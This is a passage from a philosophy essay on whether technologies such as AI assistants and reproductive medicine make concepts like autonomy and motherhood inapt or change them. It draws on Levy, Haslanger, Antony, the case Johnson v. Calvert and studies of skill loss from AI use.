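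## Autonomy in thought and action

A mathematician who relies on a certificate for a proof she has not read may know the theorem and still feel that she has not thought for herself. People often use the word "autonomy" for what she lacks. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces it to politics, where it meant a city's ability to make its own laws. Immanuel Kant later made moral self-government the basis of human dignity. Philosophers now use "autonomy" for several things that a person can have or lack separately.

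Suppose Ana, a hospital doctor in her second year, consults an AI assistant about almost every patient. She enters the symptoms and test results and usually adopts the assistant's diagnosis. She is happy to work this way because the assistant is right more often than she is and she gets home in time to see her children.

### Three verdicts on one doctor

Personal autonomy means running one's own life. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move him. If he lights up anyway, he acts on a desire that he does not endorse. Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy a few years later, but added that people must come to endorse their desires without anyone subverting their reflection by manipulating or deceiving them.

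Ana meets Frankfurt's condition, since she wants to consult the assistant and is glad that she wants to. Dworkin would also need to know how she came to want this, because her contentment would count for less if the company had designed the assistant to flatter her until she could not do without it. But neither account requires her to be able to diagnose anyone without help. Dworkin held that someone who chooses the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason.

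Ana may never have reflected on her reliance. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that accounts like these put too much weight on reflection, and that people are autonomous when their actions come from their commitments. On that view, Ana is autonomous if she follows the assistant because she cares about getting her patients the right treatment, whether or not she has ever examined her desires.

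According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the notion of autonomy because it seemed to presuppose an ideally self-sufficient person unaffected by social relationships. Later feminists tried to rehabilitate it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) gave this project its usual name. Its contributors agree that a person's relationships and social position affect how far she can govern herself, and some think that these partly constitute her autonomy.

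Suppose the hospital gives Ana eight minutes per patient and makes her write a justification only when she disagrees with the assistant. After a year she no longer trusts her own judgement. Many relational theorists would say that she has lost autonomy, and that her contentment doesn't show otherwise, because people often adjust their wishes to what their circumstances allow. The assistant's maker also has power over her. Writers for Brookings complain that when people use AI models through a company's own application, the company sets all the rules and restricts users' control over their context.

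Epistemic autonomy is governing one's own beliefs and inquiry. A patient's daughter might ask Ana why she has ruled out a blood clot. If Ana can only answer that the assistant ruled it out, she hardly governs that belief. She governs it better if she can say what would count against the diagnosis and knows which kinds of cases the assistant tends to get wrong.

One of Ana's colleagues resents the assistant and uses it only because he is afraid of losing his job. He works out his own diagnosis before he looks at the assistant's. Frankfurt would find him less autonomous than Ana, because he wishes this fear did not move him, but his epistemic autonomy is much greater than hers. So AI can threaten one kind of autonomy without threatening another.

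### Levy against intellectual autonomy

Philosophers who argue for giving up a concept of autonomy have mostly meant epistemic autonomy. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) argues that it should no longer count as an intellectual virtue, a character trait of a good thinker. He writes "intellectual" where others write "epistemic", but thinks most philosophers treat the two as synonyms. He argues that "autonomy" is a misleading name for skill at weighing other people's word against one's own thinking, because people who have this skill mostly show it by thinking with others or deferring to them. He does not want people to believe whatever they hear.

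Levy imagines a planet like ours whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They define it as ignoring the right people, at the right time and to the right degree, so it often calls for respectful listening. They would agree with us about every particular case, but the name would make them quick to notice chances to silence someone and slow to criticise hecklers. Our own philosophers qualify intellectual autonomy in a similar way. Nathan King, for example, says it requires thinking for ourselves while relying on others neither too much nor too little. Levy thinks we should be suspicious of any concept that needs such a disclaimer.

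Levy also thinks the ideal of finding everything out for oneself does harm. People who reject vaccines or climate science often tell others to do their own research, and their critics usually respond by mocking them for not having done any. Levy takes this to show that even the critics accept the ideal, though he admits in a note that he knows of no systematic study of such responses.

Levy would replace autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", a term from Heather Battaly, who defines it as a disposition to think with other people and sources and to consult them. Battaly wants to keep autonomy as a separate virtue, because a person can go wrong in one without going wrong in the other. Her example is a woman who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Nobody is reliable on this question, so the woman has not ignored anyone who knows the answer, but she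 has thought for herself where she should have formed no belief. Levy replies that she would have to listen to astronomers and biologists to learn that nobody knows, so she has also failed to defer.

This reply works for extraterrestrial life but not for every question. A woman who firmly believes that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even can tell without an expert that she is guessing. Battaly's division seems to describe her better.

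Levy is more persuasive against Robert Roberts and W. Jay Wood, who hold that an autonomous thinker can let a tradition or an expert guide her if she has made that guidance her own by understanding it. Levy replies that if she understands a body of thought thoroughly, she no longer relies on anyone else, and if she doesn't, she falls short of autonomy on exactly the topics where she needs other people. Ana would not need the assistant if she understood every diagnosis as well as this account demands.

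Levy's argument gives little support to the claim that technology makes concepts inapt. If he is right, INTELLECTUAL AUTONOMY was misleading long before chatbots, so it resembles RACE more than DEATH. The problem may also be mainly with the word, since King and Levy would admire nearly the same thinkers, and Levy wants to change which of their habits we treat as central.

Levy has kept the word "autonomy" elsewhere. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, he leads a research project, begun in 2022, to rethink epistemic autonomy in light of people's dependence on one another. The project led to a book with J. Adam Carter in October 2026. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy keep the concept of epistemic autonomy but revise how it is understood, arguing that any form of it worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. Catherine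 Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, also keeps the concept. As The MIT Press Podcast's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology"* (2026) explains, she thinks that autonomy and interdependence strengthen each other, because people correct themselves by shared standards and then contribute to those standards.

### Measuring epistemic autonomy

Whether the ideal of thinking for oneself does harm is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually study it with questionnaires in which people rate how strongly they agree with statements. *The Pitfalls of Epistemic Autonomy without Intellectual Humility* (Beebe, 2024) reports two pilot studies and the first results of a larger series. People who scored high on epistemic autonomy but low on intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to admit that one may be wrong, believed more misinformation, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and trusted scientists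 less.

Battaly, in a reply for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, discusses James Beebe's scales and describes his aim as comparing people who are autonomous but not humble with people who are both. A difference between these groups shows how much humility matters among independent thinkers. Researchers would also have to study humble people who seldom think for themselves to learn what independence itself does. A correlation between scales cannot show whether independence leads people to conspiracy theories or whether people who distrust scientists start describing themselves as independent.

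Suitable statements for such a scale are also hard to write. A careful scientist would agree with the invented statement "I prefer to make up my own mind", but so would someone who thinks the moon landings were faked. Adding King's qualification does not help, because hardly anyone believes they rely on others too much or too little. Beebe himself distinguishes the virtue of autonomy from its "more vicious cousin, strong intellectual individualism", and finds the relationship between them complex.

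Tomas, Nera and Schöpfer (2022), in *'Think for Yourself, or Others Will Think for You'*, built a scale to measure epistemic individualism directly, using three studies with 1,952 participants. They started from the puzzle that researchers had used it to explain both critical thinking and belief in conspiracy theories. *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026) relies less on how people see themselves. It used a perceptual task to test whether people drawn to conspiracy theories prefer first-hand evidence to other people's testimony, and found only a weak link.

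These findings give Levy modest support, since people who pride themselves on independence and lack humility seem to believe more falsehoods. But they fit Beebe's conclusion that autonomy must be paired with humility at least as well as they fit Levy's proposal to drop the term. The weak result in the perceptual task also suggests that many people who say "do your own research" are fairly willing to take someone's word for things if they like the source.

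### From colleagues to chatbots

If good thinkers depend on others, Ana's dependence on her assistant might simply be good thinking. Levy also discusses tools, and in *Outsourcing Without Fear?* considers a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Lynch in which people come to rely almost entirely on networked information and the network then fails. One lesson would be to hand over specialised tasks freely but keep using general-purpose capacities. A brain implant that translated Sanskrit would then be harmless, and one that did calculus might be too, as long as its owner still did other mathematics.

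But Levy doubts that general capacities would save anyone if the networks failed. Members of John Franklin's Arctic expedition starved in a region the local Netsilik people regarded as rich in food. The explorers may have been very able, but they lacked knowledge that generations of other people had built up. Levy concludes that building spare capacity into our networks would be wiser than relying on them less.

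This defence applies to much of Ana's behaviour. She already relies on laboratories she has never visited and drug trials she has never read. But parts of Levy's case against autonomy assume that the other party is a person.

His good thinker filters what she hears instead of simply deferring. She considers whether the speaker is competent, whether other experts agree, and whether the speaker shares her values, which would give her some reason to think the speaker isn't exploiting her. Ana can check an assistant's competence if someone has tested it on patients like hers. As with the chatbots and the mushroom, agreement among several assistants gives her less reason to trust them than agreement among doctors would. Shared values give her the least reason, because a company can train its assistant to express whatever values its customers like.

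Interdependence is also mutual. Ana learns from a senior colleague, and he may learn from her when she notices something he missed. But her conversations with the assistant may never change it. If they don't, the dependence is one-sided, and calling it "interdependence" would be misleading by Levy's own standards for naming.

The effect on groups is harder for Levy to accommodate. He concedes that autonomy might have one advantage over interdependence, because groups of independent thinkers can be more accurate than their members. Suppose eleven doctors each diagnose a difficult case correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. By a rule that Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century, a majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the diagnosis of one assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate,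 but the group becomes slightly less accurate, and its members no longer disagree when it is wrong. Real doctors' errors are never fully independent, so the actual loss would be smaller or might disappear.

Levy answers the general worry by pointing to institutions such as peer review, which make good use of dissent and which he counts as a way of thinking together. That is a good answer where people do dissent. A hospital could preserve some dissent by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the assistant's, as Ana's colleague does, but then it would be asking them to think for themselves first.

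Some philosophers value autonomy because it makes people answerable for what they believe. According to Levy, Tanesini argues in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices* that only an autonomous person can be an informant, and not merely a source of information as tree rings are, a distinction she takes from Craig. Levy replies that someone who filters testimony well is just as answerable. That is true of a doctor who can say why she trusts the laboratory. But if Ana can only repeat what is on the screen, she tells her patient's daughter nothing that the daughter couldn't read for herself. Ana would still be responsible for a mistake. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who hand over work to AI enhancements are no less responsible for errors in the result.

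### What people can do when the assistant is gone

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as solving equations, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They argue that because people acquire skills by practising, anyone who gives the practice to AI will almost certainly learn less. One of their examples is an experiment in which high-school students learned new mathematics either without AI or with one of two AI tools.

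In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students in Turkey. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and withheld the answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower and those who had used the hints did about as well.

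The experiment measured a skill, so it does not bear on personal autonomy as Frankfurt and Dworkin understand it. A student could learn less mathematics and fully endorse having done so. The experiment does bear on epistemic autonomy if that includes being able to work things out. Another of its results is more directly relevant. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* calls this kind of error, in which people keep an illusion of competence while they become dependent, "autonomy self-deception". Its main claim is that the degree of autonomy depends on the user. For example, a nine-year-old who writes with Grammarly has very little autonomy, while a professional editor who uses it keeps most of hers.

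Professionals can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of cases before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have changed, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

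TIME (2026) describes another experiment, on judgement, in which researchers at the University of Chicago and the University of Toronto had people analyse documents and write a critical argument, with access to AI at different stages. Among people who had enough time, those who used AI from the beginning did worse, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's first framing of the issue. Those who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. But when time was short, having AI from the beginning improved performance.

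This is better evidence about epistemic autonomy than an exam score, because people who adopt someone else's framing have given up part of the inquiry. It also supports the relational theorists, because whether early use helped or hurt depended on how much time people had, and Ana's hospital decides how much time she has. A manager who worries about her independence could do more by giving her fifteen minutes per patient than by telling her to think for herself.

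### Claire's beliefs

People can also lose some control over their beliefs without losing any skills. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) calls this control epistemic agency, which is close to epistemic autonomy. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Patrick Bondy, Claire grows up among racists and comes to believe that white people are superior. She later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it.

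Mark Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI could make this harder for Claire. A political group could use AI to identify her as receptive and send her racist propaganda. Recommendation systems could, without anyone intending it, leave her in an epistemic bubble where she rarely meets an opposing view. AI could also make statistics the default kind of knowledge. She might keep seeing that skin colour correlates with success in her society but seldom see an explanation of why, so the correlation would seem to confirm her old belief.

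Claire is still free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to a supermarket that puts some products at eye level. Customers can still buy anything, but some choices take more effort. For Claire, keeping the belief she grew up with takes the least effort.

His argument rests on a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often AI has these effects. AI can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Thomas Costello and two colleagues published in 2024, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4, which had instructions to argue against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But making a belief easier to change doesn't always give a person more control over it. Claire would have very little control over her beliefs about race if the same chatbot could talk her into racism as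 easily as out of it. Coeckelbergh's concept is most useful if it covers her ability to respond to good reasons as well as the effort it takes her to change her mind.

Claire's case also raises a difficulty for Levy. He considers the objection that people who grow up surrounded by falsehoods could accept them and still display intellectual interdependence, because they would be deferring as they should. He grants that his concept does not capture every such problem, and says that any virtue of managing our dependence on others has the same limit. So we need another concept to explain what was wrong with Claire's position while she was still deferring to her neighbours, and EPISTEMIC AGENCY is such a concept.

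### When AUTONOMY would stop working

One reason to doubt that AI makes AUTONOMY inapt is that people use the concept to detect this kind of dependence. As with HONEST in a town of liars, the concept may matter more when fewer people live up to it. The exam scores in Turkey alarmed people because they thought students should be able to do mathematics by themselves. Coeckelbergh's warnings would make no sense to someone who had stopped caring whether Claire governs her own beliefs.

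Replacing autonomy with interdependence would make some of this harder to express. Battaly allows that people can rely too much on reliable others when developing their own thinking matters more than getting the right answer. Levy could explain this by saying that a student who never learns mathematics will have nothing to contribute when people think together. That is a good reason as long as others need her contribution. If AI systems eventually did all useful mathematics better than she could, anyone who still thought she should learn some would need a different reason. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, starts from the thought that any healthy intellectual life includes thinking some things through for oneself, although asking an expert is usually a better way to reach the truth. Levy leaves room for such a reason when he distinguishes the capacities people need to flourish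 from those it is important for beings like us to develop.

The reply shows that dependence alone does not make AUTONOMY inapt, but it does not show that the concept can handle every new case. A stronger argument for inaptness would resemble the case of death, in which a technology separated features that had always gone together. People who let someone else do their thinking have usually been in that person's power too, like a wife whose husband made every decision about money. One complaint about lost autonomy could cover her ignorance of the accounts, her obedience and her inability to explain where the money went. Ana has stopped doing much of her own thinking, but nobody orders her to agree with the assistant, and she could stop using it tomorrow if the hospital gave her more time.

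People who know all this about Ana could still disagree about whether she is autonomous, and the word would not help them decide what to do. If she has lost a skill, she needs practice. If the hospital's rules push her to agree, the hospital should change them. If she cannot explain her diagnoses, she may need an assistant that shows the reasons for its output. But philosophers had separate concepts for these losses before there were AI assistants, so the solution is to specify which kind of autonomy is meant. Van de Poel distinguishes generic concepts, which people use for many purposes, from specific ones made for a single purpose. AUTONOMY is generic, and a hospital writing rules for its doctors needs a more specific concept.

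Children who use such an assistant from the time they learn to talk may be a harder case. To apply Dworkin's account, we have to judge whether manipulation has subverted a person's reflection, which assumes that we can tell manipulation from ordinary upbringing. With parents we usually can, because we know roughly what they want for their children and how they go about it. Suppose an assistant has helped form a girl's tastes, habits of reasoning and standards for judging her own desires, and its makers wanted her both to thrive and to keep subscribing. If people knew everything about how this had happened and still could not say whether she had been brought up or manipulated, they would be in much the same position as doctors who cannot say whether a patient on a ventilator is alive.

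## The objection that beliefs change while concepts stay the same

People can know every fact about a case and still disagree about which concept applies to it. This happened in California in 1990, when two women claimed to be the mother of the same baby. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy, but her ovaries still produced eggs. She and her husband, Mark, signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm and to give up her parental rights for $10,000. The couple and Johnson quarreled before the birth and went to court.

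In 1993 the Supreme Court of California held, in *Johnson v. Calvert*, that both women had acceptable proof of motherhood, Calvert because she was genetically related to the child and Johnson because she had given birth. State law allowed a child only one natural mother. The court therefore chose Calvert, because she had intended to bring about the birth of a child and raise it as her own.

Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. Adoption had long allowed a different woman to raise the child, but only egg donation and surrogacy with another woman's egg separated genetic motherhood from pregnancy. The concept MOTHER therefore seems to have stopped working, as in the ventilator case. A critic can reply that the concept stayed the same. People had believed that the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother, and they learned that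 this was no longer true.

### The argument

A critic can say the same about death, love or knowledge. As a general argument, the objection runs like this:

1. When a technology produces a case that people find hard to classify, the concept they already have either covers the case or doesn't.
2. If people end up classifying the case as the concept requires, they have discovered something about what it always covered. Their conception has changed, but their concept has not.
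3. If they end up classifying it in some other way, they have taken up a different concept and changed the subject.
4. So the technology has not changed the original concept, whatever people decide.

Even if the conclusion is true, a concept could become inapt without changing, because people could have good reason to replace it once it no longer served their purpose. To rule this out, the critic has to add that people who respond sensibly to a new technology are always making discoveries. The first premise is also doubtful, because a concept that people have used only for familiar cases may not determine whether it applies to an unfamiliar one.

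### Strawson on changing the subject

The idea that a new concept changes the subject comes from Strawson's 1963 criticism of Carnap's method of explication. Strawson compared explication to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but that some jobs need a special tool. This is a good defense of explication for specialized work, but it doesn't help someone whose question is about the heart in the everyday, emotional sense.

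Hopster and colleagues accept that astronomers changed the subject when they redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto. But they think science is better off discussing the narrower group, and that changing the subject is sometimes the right response to a problem.

This reply works less well for MOTHER. A woman born to a surrogate who asks who her mother is may want to know whose body she grew in or whose face she inherited. If a lawyer tells her that her mother is whoever intended to raise her, she can fairly complain that this wasn't her question. But the California court had a different question to answer, which was who would be the baby's legal parent. Strawson's charge is sound against people who offer a new concept as the answer to an old question, but others can still say that they now have a different question to answer.

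### Externalism about meaning

The premise about discovery draws on externalism, the view that what a word or concept refers to depends partly on the world and not just on what its users believe. Hilary Putnam defended it in 1975 by imagining a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam argued that "water" even then referred to H2O here and to the other compound there.

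Tyler Burge extended externalism to social life in 1979. In his example, a man who has had arthritis in his ankles for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge holds that the man had the same concept as the doctor all along, because he was relying on how his community uses the word, and that he had a false belief about arthritis.

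Externalism explains much of the history of motherhood well. In a play by Aeschylus, Apollo argues that a mother isn't really a parent and only nurses the father's seed. Karl Ernst von Baer first identified a mammal's egg only in 1827. The Greeks could still say correctly who was whose mother, so it seems right that they had our concept of a mother but a mistaken conception of what a mother is.

Egg donation differs from the case of water. The samples that people called "water" shared one chemical structure, which explained how they behaved. The women whom people called mothers because they had borne a child shared two features, since each had supplied an egg and been pregnant. Those features always occurred together until the 1980s, so no laboratory can find out which one people had been referring to. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field described a similar case in physics. Newton's word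 "mass" corresponds to two quantities in relativity theory, and nothing in Newton's usage favoured one over the other. Field concluded that the word had partially referred to each. If MOTHER was like that, the first premise of the objection is false, because the concept neither covered Johnson nor excluded her.

Externalism does not guarantee that concepts stay the same either. Gareth Evans pointed out that a version of the name "Madagascar" once applied to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Later speakers meant to use the name as others did, yet it came to refer to the island. If what a word refers to depends on the world and on other people, its reference can change without anybody deciding to change it.

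### Löhr's question

Guido Löhr, who helped to classify the kinds of conceptual disruption, raises the objection as a question in his 2023 paper *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* According to the abstract on PhilPeople, new technologies can challenge basic distinctions such as those between person and object, or dead and alive. Löhr asks whether this changes the concepts or merely our "operationalizations and applications" of them. An operationalisation is a practical test for something. A better thermometer, for example, gives people a new test for fever but doesn't change what a fever is.

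Early pregnancy tests, like the thermometer, improve people's beliefs, because they show that a woman is pregnant sooner than she could otherwise have known. But Veluwenkamp et al. also name them, alongside the ventilator, as a cause of strong disagreement about when a concept applies. People disagree, for instance, about whether pregnancy starts when an egg is fertilised or when the embryo implants in the womb, and an even more sensitive test would not settle this.

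Some cases do fit the objection. Hopster and colleagues, who include Löhr, discuss the democratic public sphere, the space in which citizens debate their country's affairs. Social media have made it hard to say where this space is, but Hopster and colleagues think one could argue that the concept is still adequate and people have simply developed several conceptions of it. They compare this with John Rawls's view that people can share the concept of justice while holding rival conceptions of it, such as his own theory.

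Löhr argues that philosophers should stop concentrating on whether individual concepts change. This fits the way disruption tends to spread across related concepts. Hopster and colleagues point out that reproductive technology affects MOTHER, FATHER, PARENT, BIRTH and PERSONHOOD together. We can describe how people's inferences have changed without saying which concept has changed. For example, people used to infer "she is his mother" from "she gave birth to him", and now they might first ask whether she was a surrogate.

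The critic can still ask whether that old inference was part of the concept or just a well-supported belief. To decide, Marchiori and Scharp would ask whether someone who rejected it seemed to be using the word differently. If a nurse in 1950 had said that a woman giving birth would not be the baby's mother, her colleagues would probably have taken her to mean that someone was adopting the baby. Today they might take her literally. This suggests that the concept has changed but doesn't prove it, because her colleagues in 1950 may just have been unable to imagine how the remark could be literally true.

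### Antony's case against revising concepts

In *Politics, Words, and Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Louise Antony argues that nobody can deliberately revise a concept and that social reformers don't need to. She criticizes Haslanger's project of improving concepts such as WOMAN, though she shares most of Haslanger's politics.

Antony separates words from concepts. Words refer by convention, and people can change conventions. Concepts are the basic elements of thought, and like the philosopher Jerry Fodor she regards them as the vocabulary of an inner language. Her evidence is that infants reason about objects and people before they can talk, and that crows have worked out how to reach a grub floating in a tube of water by dropping in stones to raise the water. This is good evidence that some thinking needs no public language, but it doesn't show that anyone had the concept MARRIAGE or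 BRAIN DEATH before people talked about such things, and technology disrupts concepts of this sort. Antony answers that new words mostly abbreviate combinations of concepts that people already have. If so, people can at least make new combinations when they need them.

She then argues that what a concept picks out is a matter of fact, whatever its users believe or want. An eighteenth-century sailor who thought that whales were fish was wrong. Yet she treats the word "atom" differently. The word originally meant the ultimate constituents of reality, but physicists discovered that the things they called atoms had parts. Either the word had changed its reference or those things had never been atoms, and Antony says that neither answer is correct, because the relation between words and what they refer to isn't definite enough. She doesn't explain why the relation should be more definite for concepts,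 and she admits that she has no theory of how a concept gets its reference. Her method for finding the reference is to collect the individuals whom many people judge to fall under the concept and see what they have in common. For MOTHER, that method would have identified both genes and pregnancy.

Her central argument is that trying to revise a concept is incoherent. People who want to change WOMAN have to use the concept to form that intention. They would have to think that WOMAN, in the old sense, should mean WOMAN, in the new sense, and the two references would conflict.

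But people can think about a concept without using it, just as they can discuss the word "dog" without discussing dogs. A reformer could intend the concept she now expresses with "mother" to come to apply to whoever plans to raise a child. Her intention may fail, but it isn't incoherent. Antony is right that nobody can change a concept by wishing, but the same is true of accents, and some people change theirs with months of practice. Antony's argument also concerns only deliberate change. The doctors who developed egg donation wanted to help infertile women, and any effect on the concept MOTHER was a by-product.

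Antony presents reformers with a dilemma. If WOMAN already picks out people by their social role, as she believes, reformers don't need to revise it. If it picks them out by their biology, reformers can't revise it. Like the first premise of the general objection, the dilemma assumes that the concept already settles the disputed cases.

She has three reasons for thinking that revision is politically unnecessary or even unhelpful. First, a concept doesn't commit its users to any opinion, so people can assert or deny that trans women should be allowed to use the ladies' room whichever concept of woman they have. Second, if "woman" meant someone subordinate to men, as in Haslanger's revision, the important truth that women are subordinated would become as trivial as the statement that bachelors are unmarried. Third, legislators can change words. Under state laws in the United States, rape was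 once defined or understood so that a husband could not commit it against his wife, and reformers removed that exclusion without revising anybody's concepts.

The point about triviality is a good objection to definitions that include what people are trying to discover. It doesn't count against BRAIN DEATH, since nobody was doing research to find out whether brain-dead patients had lost the function of their brains. The point about legislation fits concepts that courts apply, such as MARRIAGE and legal motherhood, but not LOVE. Antony's first point depends on her view that a concept's only purpose is to refer to things. But people usually have a reason for referring to some things and not others, and a concept can pick out the wrong group for that purpose. SEA CREATURE, for example, refers successfully but did not suit biologists.

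### Revising without changing the subject

Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, accepts externalism but denies that it makes revision impossible. She distinguishes two ways to improve how we think. In epistemic amelioration, people come to understand better what a concept already covers. Her example is Asha, who loves the pink-flowered redbuds of Massachusetts in spring and the shady spicewoods of Kentucky in summer, and realises that they are the same species when a friend calls a spicewood a redbud. Only her beliefs change, which according to the objection is always the case. In semantic amelioration, people change what the concept covers. For instance, "lunch" once meant a light meal at any time.

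The critic will say that a concept's content is essential to it, so people who change what it covers have a new concept under an old name. Haslanger answers with the example of the metre. Officials have fixed its length at least six times since 1798, using different devices, and some of these changes altered it very slightly. She thinks it is reasonable, though not required, to say that the concept METRE survived these changes and that its content was corrected. She grants that the metre is a special case, because people defined it on purpose and knew what they wanted from it.

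For concepts that nobody designed, Haslanger looks at the concept's place in a larger system. She compares this to bees, which are pollinators in the system that grows corn and producers in the system that makes honey. WATER belongs with beverages in everyday life, while H2O belongs with chemicals. If drinking water became desperately scarce, people might start to use "water" only for what they could safely drink. Haslanger thinks we could then say that WATER had changed its content but remained the same concept, because it would still belong with beverages.

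On this view, MOTHER can remain the same concept when it comes to cover different people, as long as it keeps its role in how a society looks after its children. Doctors also use the concept when they ask about a patient's mother to learn about inherited disease. A family court and a genetics clinic could therefore use the word for different women, and each could claim to have kept the old concept. Haslanger gives no rule for deciding between them and says that such decisions are a matter of judgement. Her argument also shows only that semantic change is coherent. She does not say that the content of any concept, even MARRIAGE, has actually changed.

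Cappelen replies to Strawson differently. According to a note in Burgess and colleagues, he takes the basic case of conceptual engineering to be revising the extensions and intensions of expressions, that is, what they apply to and what they would apply to in other circumstances. He argues in *Fixing Language* that such revision need not change the subject, though it may seem to, because topics are coarser than meanings. Two people may have slightly different standards for who counts as tall, yet if both say that Maria is tall, we report that they agree. Likewise, he thinks, the meaning of a word can shift somewhat while people go on talking about the same topic.

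This fits the dispute between Calvert and Johnson. If Calvert had used "mother" only for the genetic mother and Johnson only for the woman who gave birth, both would have spoken the truth and had nothing to argue about. But they obviously disagreed, and it is natural to say that they disagreed about who the baby's mother was. Cappelen can say this even if the word meant something slightly different to each of them. But he has no precise test for when a topic has changed, and a follower of Strawson would question our readiness to say that people are talking about the same thing.

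### Same function, same concept

Haslanger's appeal to systems is one version of functionalism, the view that a concept stays the same as long as its function does. Cappelen rejects this view. In a passage that Haslanger quotes, he argues that the word "salmon" is useful because we can use it to talk about salmon, and that beyond this, people use words for countless purposes that vary from one occasion to the next. Thomasson answers that not every use of a thing gives it a function. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver doesn't make the screwdriver a tin opener. For Haslanger, something has a function only relative to a system, and our interests determine which system we look at.

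Functionalism seems to count too many concepts as the same. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and their successors explained it by combination with oxygen. PHLOGISTON and OXYGEN played much the same role in explaining burning, but nobody thinks they are the same concept. A shared function may therefore be necessary for sameness, or at least good evidence of it, but it isn't sufficient. A functionalist could also require that a concept still apply to most of its old cases. This would distinguish MOTHER, which still applies to nearly all the women it applied to in 1970, from PHLOGISTON.

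One function of MOTHER is to identify, at the moment of birth, an adult who is responsible for the baby. Roman lawyers had a maxim that the mother is always certain, whereas they had to presume who the father was. The Californian test of intention preserves this function, since people can usually tell before the birth who plans to raise the child. English law also preserves it, by making the woman who carries a child its only mother, whoever supplied the egg. In England, Johnson would have been the legal mother at birth, and the Calverts would have needed a court order to replace her. Functionalists can say that both legal systems kept the concept and gave it different content. If so, someone could know that the concept has stayed the same and still not know who the mother is.

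### The judges still have to decide

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that moral concepts mediate the effects of technology on morality, and gives "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy" as examples. In the Calverts' case, people's rights and duties depended on which of the two women the court classified as the mother, not just on the procedure that produced the baby.

The judges would have needed much the same arguments whether they thought they were discovering what MOTHER covered or revising it. The majority reasoned that the child would not have existed without the Calverts' plan. Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, wanted to decide the case by the child's best interests. She objected that the majority had borrowed from intellectual property law in giving credit to those who first had the idea of the child, and that children aren't property. Neither argument depends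 on whether concepts can change. Hopster and colleagues report that Haslanger once proposed replacing "mother" and "father" with "parent", but the court would then still have had to decide whether Johnson was a parent.

The description does affect how we judge the past. If the court discovered what MOTHER had always covered, anyone who had called a surrogate like Johnson the mother was wrong, but if it revised the concept, they may have been right at the time. The description also affects whose opinion should count. People trying to discover what a concept covers should ask whoever has the best evidence, whereas people revising it have reason to consult those who will have to live with the result, including surrogates.

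The law's later history looks more like revision. The majority in *Johnson v. Calvert* said that a woman who gives birth to a child from a donated egg, intending to raise it, is its natural mother, so neither genes nor birth settled motherhood in general. In 2005 the same court recognised two women as the parents of twins, one of whom had supplied the eggs while her partner gave birth. Nobody had learned anything new about eggs or wombs between the two cases, but different families were coming to court and people wanted different things from the law. A critic could still say that the judges had corrected a false belief that a child can have only one mother.

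## The argument that some concepts cannot be given up

The Californian judges could revise legal motherhood because they had other concepts to reason with, such as intention, contract and a child's best interests. Some philosophers hold that a few concepts are so basic that nobody could reason their way to giving them up, because the reasoning would need those concepts. If LOVE, KNOWLEDGE or AUTONOMY is one of these, a technology might change how many people love, know or govern themselves, but could never give anyone a good reason to revise the concept.

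### What a new practice could show

In a hypothetical town a century from now, nearly everyone lives with a companion like Noguchi's Klaus. The townspeople still talk about love, but they no longer expect a partner to feel anything. They tell a visitor that their way of life has shown the old concept of love to be a mistake.

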